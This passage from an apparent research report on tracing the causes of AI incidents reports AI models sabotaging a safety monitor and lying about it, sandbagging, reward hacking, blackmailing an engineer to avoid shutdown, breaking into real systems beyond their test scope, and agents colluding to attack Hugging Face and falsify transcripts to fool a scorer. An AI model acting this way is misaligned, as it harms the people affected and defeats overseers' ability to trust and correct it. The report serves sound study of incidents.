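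Training on a single correct demonstration sharply raised Cedar's scores, which suggested that it had the ability all along, and the team raised its estimate to 96%. The team ran out of time before it could run this test on Yew. Taylor and colleagues also found that honest models sometimes improved after a demonstration, so even this test can wrongly flag an honest model. A customer who sees a wrong answer usually cannot run the test.

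The saboteurs were easier to catch because they were overt. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return empty results and reported that it had fixed the problem. The automated agent's summaries still missed two of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Incident trackers that ask a language model to summarise many articles could lose a decisive detail in the same way.

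### Narrow training, broad misconduct

The auditors in these games knew that a model might have a planted fault, so they could look for it. Someone coding press reports has to infer the cause from the misconduct, which may look nothing like the training that led to it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The broad misconduct therefore depended on the model supplying insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

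The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. As a control, they trained other copies on correct answers to the same kinds of question. Only the copies trained on incorrect advice became broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Someone coding an incident record from a news story about that answer would have no reason to suspect that training on car maintenance advice had caused it.

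Wang and colleagues then produced the same kind of misconduct with a reward signal instead of examples. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, with an automatic grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers in a narrow subject. This made the model broadly misaligned, while rewarding accurate answers did not. Either bad data or a bad reward signal can therefore lead a model to give malicious advice on unrelated matters.

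Such advice is also weak evidence of which bad data a developer used. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data, on 168 questions outside those subjects. Each version answered every question eight times, giving 1,344 answers per version.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Probability of this cause after one misaligned answer |
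|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% | 30% |
| Finance | 34.5% | 39% |
| Sports | 27.3% | 31% |

The last column gives the probability of each version, calculated with Bayes' rule, for an observer who knows that the model is one of the three, thinks them equally likely, and sees one misaligned answer. The answer barely moves the probabilities from their initial 33%. Thousands more answers might identify the financial version, but only for someone who already had the other two for comparison.

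Even the model's internals may not separate such causes. Wang and colleagues found a feature they call a "toxic persona", which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misconduct in the misaligned models. An investigator with the weights could use the feature to detect the fault, but could not tell from it which subject had been in the training data, because bad advice on many subjects activates it.

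Later training can also remove the evidence. After a model was trained on insecure code, training it on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the resulting misalignment. A developer could therefore remove such a fault in a routine update without ever knowing about it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect in conditions closer to commercial training. They told a pretrained model, through documents or a prompt, about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users, and when asked to work on the code of a safety project, it tried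 to sabotage the code in about 12% of attempts.

Two comparisons point to cheating as the cause. When the researchers prevented the model from cheating, the wider misconduct did not develop. When they let it cheat but told it during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, it cheated just as readily but mostly behaved well elsewhere. The reward signal was the same with and without the inoculation prompt, so an investigator would have needed the training prompts as well as the scoring program to predict which model would turn to sabotage.

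In the same study, safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An outsider who tested it after an incident by asking a few questions in a chat window would have seen nothing wrong.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with the openly released Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so that the model could pass mostly by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. It stayed low in runs where the model never learned to cheat and when the researchers closed the loopholes. Inoculation prompting also worked, using one added instruction: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

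They then tried to produce the same protection in advance. Before the reward-based training, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own cheating when shown it. After reward-based training, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On an average of ten measures of misconduct, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

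This result makes it risky to ask a model about the causes of its own behaviour, because the model's stated opinion of cheating did not show how cheating had changed its conduct. An incident entry would have to name both the data and the rewards as causes, as with OpenAI's goblins.

Researchers do not yet agree on how strong these effects are. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Wang and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misconduct was uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.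 The same bad data could therefore affect two companies' models differently.

### How far the results apply to real incidents

Planted causes may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a tendency that develops over all of training might be more diffuse. In the hidden-objective game, the training data also contained documents that described the fault almost by name. A developer with a badly designed reward signal would have no such documents to search for. Wang and colleagues mostly used bad advice that another model had been asked to write. With natural text by human authors, they saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

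In other ways the games may be too hard. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, and the team that built the sandbagging models was trying to defeat the investigators. That team trained the models directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it visibly. A model that learned to underperform by accident might discuss it openly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a naturally occurring fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. Their tool for describing the model's internal activity suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This hypothesis led the researchers to look for matching training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers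 left in the original language. An outsider could have noticed the Russian replies and perhaps guessed that the data was at fault, but would have needed access to the data to confirm it.

The small number of investigators is a more serious weakness. One team of outsiders failed at the hidden-objective game, and one team played the sandbagging game. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, including five from a trial round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also think their investigators would probably have caught the second sandbagging model with time to train it on the right task. A larger group of outsiders with more time might do better than any of these teams. AI agents are an imperfect substitute for human investigators, since Bricken and colleagues found that agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways people do not.

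Methods that need no internal access are also improving. Some of the best prompts in the *AuditBench* experiments gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual division into user and assistant turns. This also worked on one of the saboteur models in Treutlein's study. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. But many commercial products do not let customers send text in this form.

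Outsiders are already well placed to find causes in the prompt. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts, with no planted faults. It changes one feature of the prompt at a time, collects 30 new responses, and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case it attributed a coding error by Gemma, a Google model, to misleading parameter names. The researchers also asked agents to predict the results of such edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

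This kind of test, like re-running an incident, can answer questions about the prompt but not about training. Renaming the parameters may stop Gemma's error, but the outsider still does not know whether the model learned its assumption about those names from pretraining documents or from rewards for code that happened to follow the usual convention.

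## What developers have disclosed about causes after incidents

The organisers of the auditing games knew the cause in advance, but nobody does in a real incident. Only the developer can come close to finding it, by changing the reward signal, the training data or the model version and repeating the test. Companies occasionally publish their findings, and five of these accounts name a cause in enough detail to compare: two from xAI about Grok, two from OpenAI about ChatGPT, and one from Anthropic about Claude.

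### Causes in Grok's instructions

Grok began making off-topic remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa on 14 May 2025, including one in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. Journalists could see that its behavior had changed but not what had caused the change. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), published before xAI had commented, explained that language models reflect the people who program them, which would be true whether the cause lay in the prompt or in training.

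xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Newsday reports that an employee made the change, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the change had got around its review process.

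xAI expressed no doubt about this cause and gave little evidence for it beyond the time of the edit. The timing does support the company, though. Grok's remarks stopped within a few hours, which is much faster than a company can normally retrain a model, so an outsider could reasonably have suspected the prompt or the scaffolding without any statement from xAI.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Outsiders could read Grok's system prompts because xAI had put them on GitHub after the May incident, as The Decoder (2025) reports. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 9 July, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, blamed the posts on Grok being "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The next day, Czopek (2025)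 suggested in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's instructions, its training and the material it collects had all probably contributed.

xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. Late on 7 July, it had updated some code that ran upstream of the bot, and the update had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. Willison (2025) posted part of the statement, in which xAI reported "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. An ablation is a test in which researchers remove one component and check whether the behaviour persists. xAI named three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

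Czopek had therefore suspected the right layer, but the line she found in the published prompt was not one of the three, which came from a part of the system that readers could not see. Musk's remark was also partly right, since a bot told to match the tone of a hateful post will tend to go along with its author. A coder who followed the news could have recorded the cause as the user's input on 9 July, the published prompt on 10 July, and the scaffolding that supplied the old instructions on 12 July.

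xAI also said that the faulty update was independent of the language model behind Grok. This is true of the update, but it does not clear the model. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a differently trained model might have matched an angry user's tone without becoming antisemitic. xAI's ablations could show that Grok behaved better without the lines. To find out how much the model contributed, someone would have to give the same lines and the same posts to several models. Outsiders can attempt this because xAI published the wording.

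### Causes in the reward signal

Outsiders could date GPT-4o's flattery to the update of 25 April 2025, but could not trace it to a particular change in that update. On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin".

Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more specific account. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It says user ratings probably made the shift towards flattery larger, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

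Changes that each look harmless can cause trouble together. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter the user. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. Training uses a weighted average of the two signals, and two changes in the update each move 0.2 of the weight to user ratings.

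| Changes in the update | Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Either one alone | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Candid answers earn more reward than flattering ones when a developer tests each change alone, but training rewards flattery when both changes are in place. Removing either change would fix the fault, so neither is the single cause. If OpenAI's account is right, the fault was a reward misspecification.

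OpenAI called this explanation an "early assessment". Its main evidence was that returning to the previous version of GPT-4o solved the problem, which implicates the update as a whole rather than the user ratings specifically. Neither post mentions a version trained without the user ratings, which would have tested their role directly. Before the rollback, OpenAI had also reduced much of the flattery by editing the system prompt, which could have misled a coder about the cause.

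OpenAI had better evidence about why its models mentioned goblins. Users had complained about ChatGPT's manner since GPT-5.1, but neither their complaints nor the instruction in Codex pointed to a reward signal. OpenAI considered whether the models had picked up an internet trend, but rejected this explanation because a trend should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. The figures for the Nerdy personality imply that its responses contained "goblin" about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

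In OpenAI's comparison of reward scores, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 showing the effect. If the signal had been equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would have favoured them in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores for creature words were.

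OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which further suggests that the habit had spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be unclear which change mattered more.

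### A cause in what training left out

Anthropic's case began with tests it published in 2025. In these fictional scenarios, a model working as an agent in a company's email system learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs. Models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail. Outsiders could have attributed this to the internet text that all the models had learned from, or to similar rewards in training.

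Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post by Anthropic researchers, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as the tasks that teach a model to be capable.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

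Anthropic's researchers now think the third explanation, a gap in safety training, is "largely responsible". Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. On this account, when the model faced an unfamiliar situation, it would have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does.

Several experiments fit this account. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as expected if safety training had mostly shaped the character called Claude. The researchers also trained copies of a model on invented documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching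 Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that when the company ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour decreased only slightly. If the rewards in that training had encouraged blackmail, the misbehaviour should have increased.

The case against the second explanation is weaker. It rests largely on the finding that models became better behaved during reward-based training, but Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used training tasks that target harmlessness. Capability tasks, which the second explanation blames, might have had a different effect. The success of the stories is also indirect evidence about the cause, because good examples could make a model behave better wherever its bad habits came from. To test the role of science fiction directly, Anthropic would have to repeat the pretraining without the stories about hostile machines.

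Anthropic's technical post about the result emphasises gaps in the company's own safety training. On X, however, Anthropic wrote that "the original source" was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Futurism's *Blame Game* presents this as an attempt to blame the internet at large. Both explanations can be true, since a model can learn a tendency from pretraining and keep it because later training fails to remove it. But a coder would probably enter "training data" from the X post and could enter "inadequate safety training" from the technical post.

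### Tests that only a developer can run

Across the five cases, the companies used three kinds of test that a reader cannot repeat on a commercial model. They compared versions, including some the public can no longer use; removed or added one component and looked for a difference; and searched the training data.

| Case | Comparing versions | Changing one component | Examining training data | Stated confidence |
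|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Not reported | Reversed the edit to the prompt | Not reported | No doubt expressed |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not reported | Removed lines from the instructions | Not reported | No doubt expressed |
| GPT-4o | Returned to the previous version | Not reported for the faulty update | Not reported | Changes "may have played a part" |
| Goblins | Compared GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Removed the reward signal and filtered the data together | Searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | The evidence "suggests" it |
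| Blackmail | Compared copies with different training | Added stories and documents | Reviewed the mix of safety training | "Largely responsible" |

The companies were most confident when they blamed instructions. This is partly reasonable, because a developer can delete a line from a prompt and test the same model again within minutes. Removing a reward signal requires training another model, and results may vary between training runs.

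Comparing releases is easier but less conclusive. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the interviewer asks Anthropic researchers why a certain habit became more common between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. One replies that the differences between Claude models are "so far from being controlled experiments" that it is hard to say much about the habit's origin. Kutasov and colleagues made a much better comparison by training copies with and without the invented documents, because they chose how the copies would differ.

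### When a developer is wrong about its own model

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning traces, and the company took this to mean that they believed it was one.

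On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company had since tested Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. It showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

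The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. A line in the model's input stating that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading by that route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload.

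In these results, the model's conduct changed little when the evidence did, so a simple mistake about its surroundings explains the behaviour less well. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. An outsider with only the original transcript would have had the same reasoning traces that misled the company.

Anthropic did not find where in training the bias came from. Transcripts from reward-based training contained examples of it, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged the bias directly. The company suspects that recklessness has a different origin. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, it proposed that practice tasks which models could pass by cheating had contributed to recklessness. To test this, it trained a version of Claude on 80 such tasks.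 In a simulation based on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did. The result shows that a large amount of cheating in training can lead to this kind of conduct, but the models in the incidents were trained differently, so this explanation of their conduct remains a hypothesis.

The revised account has not always reached the people who record incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its monitor from 1 September, attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments and calls them a malfunction, although Anthropic had named the two alignment failures the day before. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, which covers the September report, also states that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".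 The misconfiguration was certainly a cause, since the breaches could not have happened without it, but the model's willingness to continue was also a cause, and the incident record omits it.

### How much weight to give a disclosure

A company explaining an incident has better evidence than an outside coder, but also a stake in the answer. The coder can use Bayes' rule to account for both. Suppose the coder considers the prompt and the training equally likely causes of a fault, and the company blames the prompt. If the prompt were the cause, the company would say so with a probability of 0.9. But it might also blame the prompt if training were the cause, because a prompt is easy to fix and a fault in training may affect its other products. If that probability is 0.3, the company's statement raises the odds that the prompt was the cause from even to three to one.

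Now suppose the company blames its own reward signal. If it would admit this half the time when it was true, but would wrongly blame itself only 2% of the time when it was false, the odds become 25 to one that the explanation is true. These numbers are invented, and real companies differ, but they show why an admission against a company's interest can be stronger evidence than a confident statement that suits it. Training-level explanations aren't always against the company's interest, though, since Anthropic can also blame internet text, which it did not write.

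xAI's statements fit the first pattern. It had already attributed an earlier incident, in February 2025, to an "unauthorized" change to Grok's prompt, according to The Decoder. Two similar explanations in three months could mean that xAI controlled its prompts badly or that it found the explanation convenient. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o contains more that a company would rather not publish. Some of its expert testers had thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users in its trial liked it.

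In its August post, Anthropic disclosed training problems that journalists were not in a position to discover. The company had to undo three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned this from practice tasks that did mention one. Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed tasks, and that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning traces, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

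Companies also decide which faults to explain, and when. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025 and published its account in late April 2026. By then, according to Tokenfeed (2026), Wired had already reported the instruction in Codex. Most published cases concern faults that the public noticed or that a company found in its own tests, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often incidents begin in prompts or in training. A fault that nobody outside the company noticed, or whose cause its lawyers preferred to keep private, would probably be missing.

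Companies do not always know what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause of GPT-4o's flattery was not obvious even to OpenAI. Early explanations are particularly unreliable. Musk's account of Grok and OpenAI's first account of GPT-4o each lasted three days, and Anthropic's account of the break-ins lasted about a month. A coder who enters a company's first statement should record its date and return to the entry later.

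The most useful disclosures contain something that outsiders can test. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about goblins, so users can check whether GPT-5.5 has the habit for as long as OpenAI offers the model. That would confirm the habit, but users would still have to take OpenAI's word that the Nerdy reward caused it. Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can dispute its interpretation of the model's reasoning. Outsiders have nothing comparable for the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and has published neither its weights nor the ratings that helped train it.

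## Outside investigators with access, and mandatory reports

A company's own account of a failure includes only what the company chooses to publish. Outside investigators can learn more, but how much depends on whether the law lets them demand records or the company merely invites them in. Accident investigators in the United States have long had the legal power to demand records, and in 2018 they used it to investigate an accident involving a self-driving car.

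### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The next day the city's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the crash would have been difficult to avoid even with a human driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. In May, *The Information* reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the software had detected her but had probably dismissed her as a "false positive", an object like a plastic bag that a car can safely ignore.

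The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that determines the probable causes of transport accidents, worked on the case for 20 months. In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the data the car had recorded:

1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and labelled her a vehicle.
2. The label then changed several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With every change the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road.
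3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an imminent collision but held back hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this pause so that the car would not brake at false alarms.
4. The car sounded an alert and began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. *The Information*'s sources were right that the car had detected her and that a guard against false alarms played a part, but they missed the changing labels, which probably mattered more. At about 44 miles an hour, the car covered roughly 24 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, and it would have needed about 28 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. Without the pause, it would probably still have hit her, though much more slowly. Comparing the two faults required a log accurate to a fraction of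 a second.

The investigators also looked beyond the software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the board also learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode.

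Federal law allows NTSB investigators to enter property, copy records and issue subpoenas. The companies involved usually take part by supplying engineers and data, but the board writes the analysis. It can remove a company from the investigation for releasing information too early, as it did with Tesla over another crash that spring. Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

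Newspapers could then report causes they could not have found themselves. In November 2019, Daily Sabah's *Uber's self-driving software wasn't aware of jaywalkers* (2019) gave the timing of the suppressed braking, and WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) explained that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. A coder who read only those two stories would have identified the causes much more accurately than one who read everything published in the first month.

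The public record was also good enough for academic research. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) used the crash to develop a framework with five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. He later applied it to AI in healthcare. In this crash, software that did not expect jaywalkers would be a technological source, and Uber's earlier decision to put one test driver in each car instead of two would be an organisational one.

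The car was easier to investigate than a chatbot in one respect, because the discarded history, the one-second pause and the omission of jaywalkers were all design decisions that Uber's engineers could explain. No engineer decides that a language model should ignore a stop command, so an investigator with the same powers would still have to work out how training produced the tendency.

### The attack on Hugging Face

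In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it did not know which model was responsible. Even with this detailed log, it could not have filled in the "developer" field of an incident database. The public found out on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test.

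A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that they might not have considered this cheating. Both claims were reasonable given what the two companies had released, but outside investigators soon had reason to doubt them.

OpenAI had agreed to let three people examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models for their analysis.

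On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, covering nearly every agent that had used a particular message board. Until the third visit, the investigators mistook an agent's name in the messages for a phase of a project. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

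The agents were supposed to work alone, each on its own cybersecurity task. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way because of unintended faults in the test. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that cheated.

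On the agents' motives, METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents expressing it | Agents with this as main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | About 60 |
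| Finding a solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 | About 30 |

Nearly every agent expressed both motives, so the finding depends on which motive the model judged to be the main one. The investigators had no time to check these judgements closely. If one in five of the agents the model put in the first group belonged in the second, the true split would be 48 to 42. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

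The investigators had stronger evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One agent noted in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of 10 to 30 transcripts found many such remarks and no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. A few agents held back from particular actions, and at least one refused to take part.

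Reasoning traces can mislead, as Anthropic found with Claude's break-ins, but those traces contained the excuse that the targets were simulated. An agent that has misunderstood its limits has little reason to write that it is exceeding them, so these remarks are good evidence of a knowing violation. The earlier news stories did not provide enough evidence to distinguish a knowing violation from a mistaken one.

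Some of the evidence was unreliable. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's disguised malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scorer. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but admit they might have missed a more skilful one.

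### What the investigators could not examine

The behavioural claim has strong support. OpenAI agreed to say what instructions the agents had received, and METR reports that these clearly limited each agent to one intended method. OpenAI itself describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An incident database could record this much with confidence.

There is less evidence for the claim about the models' dispositions. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of them. Among the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Both figures describe the same models in the same test, and neither is a general rate of misconduct. The 700 attackers also can't be treated as 700 independent trials, because the agents read each other's messages,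 gave each other assignments and sometimes pressured each other.

The setting also made a large difference. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each of the 198 was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and scaffolding of OpenAI's commercial products. The lack of that prompt and scaffolding was a deployment-level cause, whatever training had contributed.

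METR's investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. So they could not change one feature of a transcript and let the model continue, as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. The investigation's scope also excluded two questions that METR had previously proposed for such investigations: whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

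How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope. The data that METR lists are test transcripts and messages between agents, with no training data or reward signals, so its findings do not support claims about the behaviour's origin in training. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed each other, but the investigators could not pursue this. OpenAI also removed some context about the main model's training from the published report.

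The investigators could not answer even a small question about training. The agents tried to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, or inferred it from a published paper about the test. The transcripts fit both explanations.

OpenAI's technical report does make claims about causes in training. OpenAI used models to review millions of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of the main model's training runs, agents also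 increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use.

These details, unlike any news story, make it possible to distinguish the two training faults. Rewarding the copied software was reward misspecification. The messages between agents are harder to classify. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from training with an official collaboration tool, where cooperating was useful, and that resembles goal misgeneralisation. Training then rewarded some of the improvised messages, which is also misspecification.

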